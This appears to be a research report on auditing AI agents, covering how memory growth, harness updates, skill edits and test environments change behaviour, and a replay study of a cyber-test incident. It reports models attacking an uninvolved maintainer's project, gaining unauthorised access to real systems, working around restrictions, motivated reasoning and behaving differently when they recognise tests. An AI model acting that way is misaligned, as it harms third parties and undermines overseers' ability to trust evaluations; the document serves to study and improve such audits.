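Measuring interactions takes many runs. Suppose an agent fails in about 10% of runs, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. For one on/off choice, this takes about 1,100 runs, half with each setting. An interaction of the same size between two choices takes about 4,500, because the auditor has to combine four averages, each based on a quarter of the runs, instead of two averages based on half each. An interaction among three choices takes about 18,000, close to the 18,240 runs that Wiedmann and colleagues released from all their experiments. Each further choice in the interaction multiplies the number of runs by four.

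The table lists the interactions that these studies tested.

| Study | Interactions tested | Behaviour measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | All ten pairs among information, reasoning, checking, time limit and model | Score on scientific tasks |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | Harness with model, harness with benchmark | Answers to safety questions |
| Liu and Han | Harness with model | Bugs fixed |
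| Hagar | One-sentence memory with model | Sources cited |
| Dabas and colleagues | Memory with tool, in scenarios chosen to produce drift | Settings in a single tool call |

Every study in the table found at least one pair of choices that interact, so the effects of individual choices do not simply add up. None estimated an interaction among three choices. Wiedmann and colleagues tested every combination of their five choices, so other researchers could use the published runs to look for a three-way interaction.

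The results in *Safety Under Scaffolding* suggest that larger interactions exist, if the type of question counts as a factor. If the effect of map-reduce depended on the model and on the benchmark separately, every model's change on sycophancy would differ from its change over all four benchmarks by about the same amount. For Llama 4, the changes were +18.8 and +0.9 points, a difference of 17.9. For Opus 4.6, they were −16.8 and −15.5, a difference of −1.3. An auditor who knew map-reduce's average effect on each model and on each benchmark would still have predicted both results badly.

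The table omits most of an agent's configuration. Wiedmann and colleagues did not vary memory or the use of several agents. Hagar gave the agent one note at a time, whereas real memory files accumulate many. Dabas and colleagues studied a single call to a single tool. None of the five studies varied context files, skills, permissions or compaction together with anything else.

They also measured average behaviour, whereas the NIST failure studies counted how many settings it takes to trigger a particular failure. An average score can hide a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and it doesn't show how many settings combine to cause that failure. None of these experiments counted how many settings must combine before an agent deletes a file it should have kept.

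## How long an audit's result stays valid

An audit before release is more useful the longer the audited agent stays the same. If a company audits a coding agent in January and runs the same configuration in June, the January results still describe it. If the agent has changed by then, the company needs a reason to think the results still apply. People who rely on tests before release have to assume that most changes are too small to matter, while supporters of continued auditing expect results to go out of date.

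Agents change because their memory grows, vendors update the harness, users edit the instructions, and new models replace old ones. Memory can change in every session. Context files are edited often, and Wang and colleagues found a median of under three days between versions of a skill, among skills with more than one version. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses. Many of these were probably test builds. Fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases were stable versions, but that is still more than one a week. Most coding agents install updates automatically or press users to accept them. Models change less often, although Claude Code went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in about two months, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

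How long a result stays valid depends on how often such changes alter the behaviour that the audit measured. If each change had a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the result would have about an even chance of still being valid after 35 changes. If the chance were 0.1% per change, the result would have a 97% chance of still being valid.

### Growing memory

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether ordinary use can make an agent less safe without an attack. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on a diabetic patient's treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant copies details from the first patient's notes into its reply.

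Al-Tawaha and colleagues used an Enron mailbox of 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001 to count an agent's violations over time, such as leaks of private details or promises that the agent had no authority to make. The running total rose both for an agent with memory and for one without. A running total can never fall, and the emails became more frequent and more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. The rise is therefore no evidence that memory was the cause.

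The researchers separated the two by keeping the test requests fixed and varying only the memory. They fed the agent the first 200 messages of a stream, saved its memory, and tested it with 40 requests. During the tests, the agent could read the saved memory but not change it. They then reset the agent and repeated the procedure with a longer part of the stream, adding 200 messages each time.

Every request also went to the same model with no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if a judge model flagged the answer given with memory but not the one given without it, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. This excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway.

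The streams were Enron mailboxes and two invented sets of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. The researchers compared eight memory designs. The short-term design keeps only the latest messages, others search the whole history for text that resembles the request, and several save summaries.

On the invented streams, the share of requests that led to a memory-induced violation generally rose as the history grew longer. It reached 30–50% for designs that search broadly. With short-term memory it stayed flat, often at 10–20%. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at about 5–15%, and followed the same pattern.

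Summaries added another risk because they can merge facts from separate contexts. In one case, two emails gave severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The memory summarised these as a range for European staff, and the agent then promised a third employee £20,000.

It is safest to treat these rates as stress-test results, not as estimates of how often violations happen in use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a set of random requests and a set of harmless requests on which at least one memory design had already failed in a pilot. They warn against treating rates from the second set as deployment rates, and they do not specify which set produced the figures above. The random requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

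The judge model also wrongly marked many answers as memory-induced violations. A person checked a sample of 161 answers marked this way and found that only 81 were correct. These errors might increase as memory grows, because the judge wrongly flagged 17% of safe answers with memory and only 5% of those without. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue instead that the errors raise every rate equally and so cannot create a trend. The Enron trend is better evidence, since the judge's labels there matched the human checker's on 99% of the answers with memory.

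A second experiment needed no judge because the researchers planted unique passwords and keys in the agent's working environment, then searched its replies, saved files and logs for them. OpenClaw and a similar assistant, SecLaw, keep their memory in text files. In each of 20 tests, that memory included a note from an earlier session on how to do a job, such as checking that a service was running. An agent that followed the note carelessly could expose a password. The rest of the memory held 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated routine notes.

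In all seven combinations of model and assistant, exposures became more common as memory grew. The increase was steepest for Claude Haiku 4.5 and smallest for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% in OpenClaw but reached 30% in SecLaw. With 20 tests, that difference is only four exposures and could be chance, but increases in all seven combinations are harder to dismiss as chance. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

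An audit with an empty memory would therefore understate the risk from an agent in long use. Auditors can use the snapshot method to test the agent at several memory sizes, then treat the result as valid only up to the largest size tested. They probably don't need to reproduce the exact order of events, because the upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the messages. Some harnesses also limit how much memory the agent loads. Claude Code, for example, loads at most roughly 6,000 tokens of its notes file, so an auditor can test it with the file at that limit.

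The content of the memory matters as well as its size. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) mixed misleading notes into the memory, such as health advice without a vital warning. Six of the models tested gave unsafe answers in 77–89% of 108 cases in the first round. On tasks with tools, unsafe behaviour increased when simulated users praised risky shortcuts. DeepSeek-V3.2's unsafe rate rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds. A few misleading notes could therefore invalidate an audit within a single session.

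Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even accurate notes on harmless tasks made agents less safe in high-risk situations, because the notes reinforced their tendency to act rather than refuse. Memory can also change without new information. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue on theoretical grounds that an agent that keeps summarising its own notes may gradually distort them.

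A company could also monitor its agent for violations between audits. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines what the agent retrieves from memory before it answers. It caught 97–98% of the violations in the invented streams, but judging from its scores, around half of its alarms were false.

### Harness updates with the model held fixed

To isolate the effect of harness updates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same model, running on their own server. They ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, for a total of 3,500 runs. The table shows the overall change and the two updates they examined most closely.

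| Releases compared | Tokens per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First nine and the latest | 391,000 → 668,000 | No significant trend (average 30.5%) |
| v0.1.4 and v0.1.5, a day apart | 216,600 → 329,900 | 26% → 26% |
| v0.2.3 and v0.3.0 | 259,000 → 599,600 | 26% → 33% |

Every code change in these two updates passed the project's automated checks. The project had more than 300 tests of whether the software worked, but none that measured how well the agent did its job or how many tokens it used.

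The success rate ranged from 23% to 39% across the releases, but much of that variation was probably chance. When the same release attempted the same task twice, the outcomes differed about 12% of the time. With 50 tasks and two attempts at each, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 percentage points from this randomness alone.

An auditor who measured an early release's success rate would therefore have had a roughly correct figure for months, but an estimate of the agent's cost would have become badly wrong. The average number of tool calls per task also ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 across releases. More calls give an agent more opportunities to cause harm, but the experiment did not measure harm. It also covered only one harness and one model.

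### Edited skills

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when developers edit a skill. They took rules that developers had added to real skills, such as an instruction to run a certain command, and wrote requests that required those rules. They gave each request to a model once with the old version of the skill and once with the new. A program checked whether the answer contained the right command or file name. In further tests, agents carried out 80 tasks in a sandbox, where a program could check what they did.

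| Edit | Behaviour measured | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Following it in a single answer | +41 |
| New rule | Agent takes the required action, with the skill's full text in the context | +23 |
| New rule | The same, when the agent decides whether to open the skill | +12 |
| Deleted rule | Following it in a single answer | −27 to −33 |
| New wording or examples only | Following the skill's existing rules | +1.7 |
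| New rule | Applying it to requests that do not need it | +2 to +6 |

Editing a rule has a large effect on the behaviour the rule mentions and little effect on other behaviour. Adding unrelated text of the same length had no detectable effect. These results are the best evidence that, after an edit, an auditor can retest only the behaviour the edit concerns.

The average gain from a new rule was similar for older and newer models of the same family, with any difference probably under 8 points. When a new model arrives, an auditor could therefore expect a rule to affect it about as much as it affected the old one, but would still have to measure how often the new model follows the rule.

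The evidence is weakest for prohibitions and limits on permissions, the rules that matter most to auditors. These were under-represented because Wang and colleagues needed rules that a program could check by searching for text. In 29% of cases, the commit that revised a skill also changed other parts of the agent's configuration, such as CLAUDE.md, so it may be wrong to assume that only the skill has changed.

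### Changes that Anthropic's tests missed

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What testing had found |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower quality, which Anthropic accepted in return for faster answers |
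| Bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff |
| Line in the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | 16 to 20 April | No loss in several weeks of tests, but a 3% drop in a broader set run later |

Anthropic made the first change as a deliberate trade-off, so its tests missed only the other two. Claude Code's behaviour changed six times in less than seven weeks, counting the reversals. An audit of its default settings on 1 March would have been accurate for three days.

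Users had no obvious way to tell what was happening because, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains, their symptoms depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its staff nor its tests could reproduce the problems. An outside audit of the models through Anthropic's API, the interface other companies use, would have missed the problems because the changes did not affect the API.

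The idle-session bug shows why more tests of the same kind may not help. An automated test usually runs a new session without a break, and thousands of such runs would never have reached the faulty code. A test that paused the session for an hour might have reached it.

The prompt line was harder to catch because its effect was small. Suppose the 3% drop means three percentage points, and results vary between runs as much as they did for Qwen Code. Running each of 50 tasks twice before the change and twice after it would detect the drop only about one time in seven. Anthropic would need roughly 1,100 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

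Behaviour can also change when the harness, instructions and memory stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the systems that run its models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A company that compared its agent with a registered configuration would have found no difference. Anthropic's tests also missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

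### Whether testing only the changed part is sound

Testing only the changed part is sound if the change does not interact with the rest of the configuration. Suppose an agent used to fail in 2% of runs with an empty memory and 6% with a full one. After a harness update, it fails in 3% of runs with an empty memory. Without an interaction, the failure rate with a full memory should also rise by one percentage point, to 7%. But if the update also makes the harness load more old notes, that rate could be 20%, and a test with an empty memory would not reveal it.

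Anthropic seems to have encountered such an interaction, because it reports that the prompt line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep removing lines one at a time to measure their effects. Removing a line can expose a harmful combination if the harm stops without that line. But if two lines each cause the same harm on their own, removing either one will appear to make no difference.

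The strongest justification for skipping tests would come from the harness's code and output. An auditor could replay recorded sessions through the old and new versions and compare the context and tools that each gives the model. If these are identical and both versions handle the model's requests in the same way, the old results still apply to those sessions. This needs no new calls to the model, so it is practical to do for every release. But the recordings have to be varied. The idle-session bug, for example, would have shown up as missing reasoning in a session with a long pause, but not in short sessions. The comparison also can't detect faults on the vendor's servers.

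When the context does change, auditors need measurements for that kind of change. Wang and colleagues' results justify light testing after an edit to a skill's wording or examples. Nobody has shown that light testing is enough after edits to prohibitions or permissions, or after new memory notes. For harness updates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that worse results were more often associated with changes to the code that manages the context or communicates with the model than with changes to security code. But the associations were modest and came from many comparisons across only 35 releases, so they are more useful for deciding what to test first than for deciding what to skip.

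Auditors could also test how well partial testing predicts the result of a full audit. After each change, they would predict the full result from the partial tests, then run the full audit and compare the two. If about 60 predictions in a row were correct, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that partial testing fails for at most 5% of changes of that kind. With one stable release a week, this would take 60 full audits and more than a year.

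## Whether an agent under test behaves as it does in use

Even a company that runs a full audit after every release tests its agent in an artificial setting. The auditor plays the user, fills a sandbox with copied files and often replaces the web with recorded or invented pages. These choices determine what the tools do and what enters the context, so the test environment is part of the configuration. It always differs from use in at least one way, because nobody needs the work the agent is doing. Li and colleagues' weights can't correct for this, because the deployed setting never occurs in the tests. The auditor needs another reason to think the difference has little effect.

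### Tests without tools

Many safety tests give the model no tools and ask what it would do in a described situation. An auditor who relies on the answers assumes both that they carry over from the bare model to an agent and that they carry over from described situations to real ones. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* argues against the first assumption.

In the paper's example, a model at an AI company is about to be replaced. In the questionnaire version, a few short paragraphs explain this and mention that the model could secretly copy itself, and the model answers yes or no. An agent in the same position would find an email about the replacement among chat messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. It would have to work out for itself that the email mattered, and it could do far more than answer yes or no. According to the paper, the two cases differ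 in their inputs, possible outputs, interaction with the environment and internal processing, and the size of the resulting gap is an open empirical question.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured the gap in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger transfer to get round the limit. Two models each received the same 250 requests, 50 of each of five kinds, in three conditions: without tools, with a transfer tool that blocked prohibited transfers, and with one that let them through. This made 1,500 trials. The table shows how often the models broke the rules, counting written responses when they had no tools and attempted or completed transfers when they did.

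| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B, no tools | Llama 3.1 70B, tools | Mistral 7B, no tools | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Needs arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims an administrator's authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Describes an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

An auditor who tested Llama without tools would have approved an agent that broke the rules on most plain requests. The tools did not always make things worse, though, since Mistral's rate was the same with and without them in two of the five rows. (The paper's abstract gives both models a perfect record without tools, but its detailed results do not.)

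These are old open-weight models that are much weaker than current agents. A failure rate of 63% on plain requests may mean that Llama was bad at applying a limit while calling a tool, not that the tool increased its tendency to break rules. The experiment also covered only one task. It shows that a gap can be large, but it doesn't measure the gap for the agents people use now.

Yu and colleagues also recommend counting attempts, not just completed harm. On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases when the tool blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% when the tool allowed them. The recommendation is sensible, but these figures are odd support for it, because the permissive tool should have completed nearly every attempt. The paper does not explain why the completion rate was only half the attempt rate.

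### Simulated tools and recorded pages

Tests with real tools are harder to repeat, because web pages change, and riskier, because the agent can do damage. Auditors therefore often use tools that return fixed or invented results.

Hagar's experiment on one-sentence memories returned the same search results for each question, however the agent worded its search. This separates the sources that a search engine finds from those that the model chooses to cite. But in use, a note that the user distrusts the mainstream media might change the agent's search terms, and therefore the results. The experiment could not detect this, so it may have underestimated the effect of memory. Hagar also turned compaction off and started a new session for every question, which is good practice for isolating one component but unlike months of ordinary use.

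Fixed tool results only work when the auditor can predict what the agent will request. For longer tasks, another model can invent a result for each tool call, as in Petri. These results have to stay consistent across hundreds of calls. OpenAI's simulator for Codex runs became convincing only when it had access to the original run and the project's code.

The auditor can also be wrong about the environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly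 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An auditor who copies the configuration from the test's documentation will repeat such a mistake in the audit report.

### Replaying an incident with the details changed

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well models can break into computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and turned off the security safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet.

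Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to compromise a software project whose maintainer was uninvolved in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

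During the incident, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. One possible explanation was that it had misunderstood the situation and would have stopped if it had understood correctly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident with simulated tools and no internet connection.

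The harness writes a summary when it compacts a long session. They took the summary from just before a key step, removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated, and prepared 16 further clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised scope, and that the attack would affect real people. They then let the agent continue from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, or asked it a direct question about the situation.

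Sixteen clarifications can be combined in 65,536 ways. Järviniemi and colleagues chose combinations at random, with 25 runs for each even number of clarifications from 0 to 16, or 225 runs per model. This was enough because adding clarifications made no difference to what Mythos 5 did. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate in this setting is at least 89%.

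An explicit prohibition did make a difference. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the agent continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues tested the prohibition only together with all 16 clarifications, so its effect could depend on them. They also note that such limits would usually be in the system prompt or the user's request, where a model might give them more weight.

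The clarifications had a much larger effect on the agent's answers. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. An auditor who only asked questions would have been reassured by an agent that was about to continue the attack. This is stronger evidence that answers can differ from actions than the bank experiment provided, because it comes from a frontier model and the question followed the same summary as the task.

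Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently continued the attack in conditions where they answered that it would cause harm. When Järviniemi and colleagues instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the runs with 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, but in 18 of the 25 runs another model judged that the new tool results were evidence against this. Mythos 5's arguments were often poor. The most common was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which it took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers have one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the errors always favoured continuing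 with the task.

They then tested eight models on 100 new simulated exercises to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. Each exercise began with a summary of many failed attempts at an authorised target. The table shows how often the agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning for not doing so.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
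|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

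The last two rows have the same result for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because of the rules, while GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked too difficult, so GPT-5.5 might go further in an environment with fewer obstacles. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs filled the context before the test was over.

Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's separate replay, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The rate for Mythos 5 was therefore 60%, 83% or 100%, depending on the starting point, the scenario and what counted as an attack. All three figures show a serious problem, but none is the model's general failure rate, especially because each scenario was built around conditions that could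 tempt the agent to misbehave.

### Agents that recognise a test

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were more likely to recognise that they were in a test, which makes their results harder to interpret.

A model may conclude that its surroundings are simulated or that someone is testing its conduct, and these conclusions can bias a test in opposite directions. A model that believes the people it deals with are simulated might do things it would otherwise avoid, so a test that looks simulated could overstate the risk. If the model recognises a test of its conduct, it might behave better than usual, and the test would then understate the risk.

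In 89% of runs on the 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and below 10% for each of the other models. The statement was correct, because another model was inventing the results. However, Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure showing that such reasoning also appears during real work, in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

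Suppose an agent misbehaves in 30% of the runs in which it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, and never otherwise. If it reaches that conclusion in 89% of test runs and 0.76% of real runs, it will misbehave in about 27% of test runs and 0.23% of real runs, or one real run in 440. The test would overstate the risk more than a hundredfold, but a company with 10,000 runs a day would still have about 23 failures. That is a good reason to follow Järviniemi and colleagues' advice and treat bad behaviour as evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the environment as simulated.

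Whether a model recognises a test of its conduct is harder to measure. The possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, that is, of whether a model acts as its developers intend. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate could be anywhere between the two figures, or outside them if the model's reasoning leaves things out.

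The uncertainty matters if recognition changes behaviour. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 45% of tests, the auditor will see a failure rate of 5.5%. An auditor who assumed that it recognised only 2% of tests would correct this to 5.6%, still far below 10%.

Auditors also find it hard to hide who they are. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, who one of the human operators was, and when some of the institute's research had taken place.

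There is some indirect evidence that recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues read Opus 5.5's reasoning and think its clean record in the replay may be partly due to recognising the test. In Anthropic's simulated copy of one of its own incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models do better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation.

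Comparing models can't settle this, because newer models differ in both respects. A better experiment would change only the clues a single model has about its situation. The replay study did roughly this for Mythos 5. The clarifications changed its answers about whether the maintainer was real, but not its attack rate, which suggests that a sincere mistake about the simulation was not the main cause of the attacks. The equivalent experiment for Opus 5.5 would remove the signs that someone is testing its conduct, then check whether it still holds back.

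Until someone does this, results that show no misbehaviour deserve caution if the models often recognise tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage when four frontier models worked as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. How far this result applies to a real lab depends on whether the models could tell that the lab was simulated.

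### Testing without the live internet

On 9 October 2026, two weeks before AISI published the replay study, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests in July, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is.

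The case for the change is strong, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs should fail about three times in an audit of 3,000 runs, and on the live internet each failure could harm someone who never agreed to take part. The risk is greater when the auditor has turned off safeguards. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI did so because it wanted to know what the models were capable of, including whether people could misuse them for cyberattacks, and safeguards or a closed network could hide this.

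Testing offline makes some results less realistic. A coding agent in use reads current documentation, follows links that nobody anticipated and meets pages written to mislead it. Recorded pages include only what the auditor thought to save. An agent can also recognise that a service is simulated. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be GitHub and concluded that the site was real, but in another run it concluded that the site's contents were being made up.

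The replay study suggests that offline tests can still reveal serious faults, because Mythos 5 had no internet connection and still continued the attack in every run with all 16 clarifications. But the researchers built the replay from the transcript of a live run. If AISI had tested only offline, it might never have thought of the scenario. Auditors who give up live access will depend more on records of real use to decide what to simulate.

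As a compromise, an auditor can let the agent read live pages but not submit anything, although even a request for a page can send information out. The auditor can also keep the safeguards on when testing how a product behaves and turn them off only when testing what the model is capable of. Results from tests with the safeguards off apply to a configuration that most customers can't run.

### What outside auditors can see and set

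AISI could do the replay study because it had unusual access. It could run the models with security safeguards turned off and read their full reasoning. It also agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted versions. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

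The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* notes that AISI gets access to advanced models through voluntary agreements with the developers. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not check this because their access did not include detailed information about the training.

Most outside auditors see much less. A commercial agent may let users switch memory on or off, but Hagar points out that such products seldom show the memory system or give full control over it. An auditor then can't tell which notes reached the model, or change one note while keeping the others fixed. Even the model's name may not identify a stable version, because the provider can change the model without renaming it.

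Summaries of a model's reasoning can be misleading too. When AISI ran its replays with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue the task. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that writes the summaries, not from the agent. An outside auditor who saw only the summary could conclude that the agent had refused when it had carried on.

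An open harness solves some of these problems. Hagar built TRACE on Pi, a small open-source harness whose basic tools read, write and edit files and run commands. The researcher can choose a model from any of several developers and inspect everything the harness sends to it. TRACE divides memory into four parts that the researcher can set separately: what the notes contain, which ones the harness retrieves, how it words them and how it delivers them to the model. TRACE also records the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported. It can run the conditions in random order, so that a change to the model partway through is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the configuration.

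Hagar does not claim that TRACE reproduces any commercial product. Claude Code and Codex have their own prompts, tools and rules for managing context, and their developers can change these at any time. A finding from Pi may apply more directly to OpenClaw, which has been built on Pi, than to a product with a different harness. Auditors can use an open harness to identify a risky kind of memory note, then try the same note in the commercial product. If the product behaves differently, they may not be able to tell whether it handled the note safely or never loaded it.
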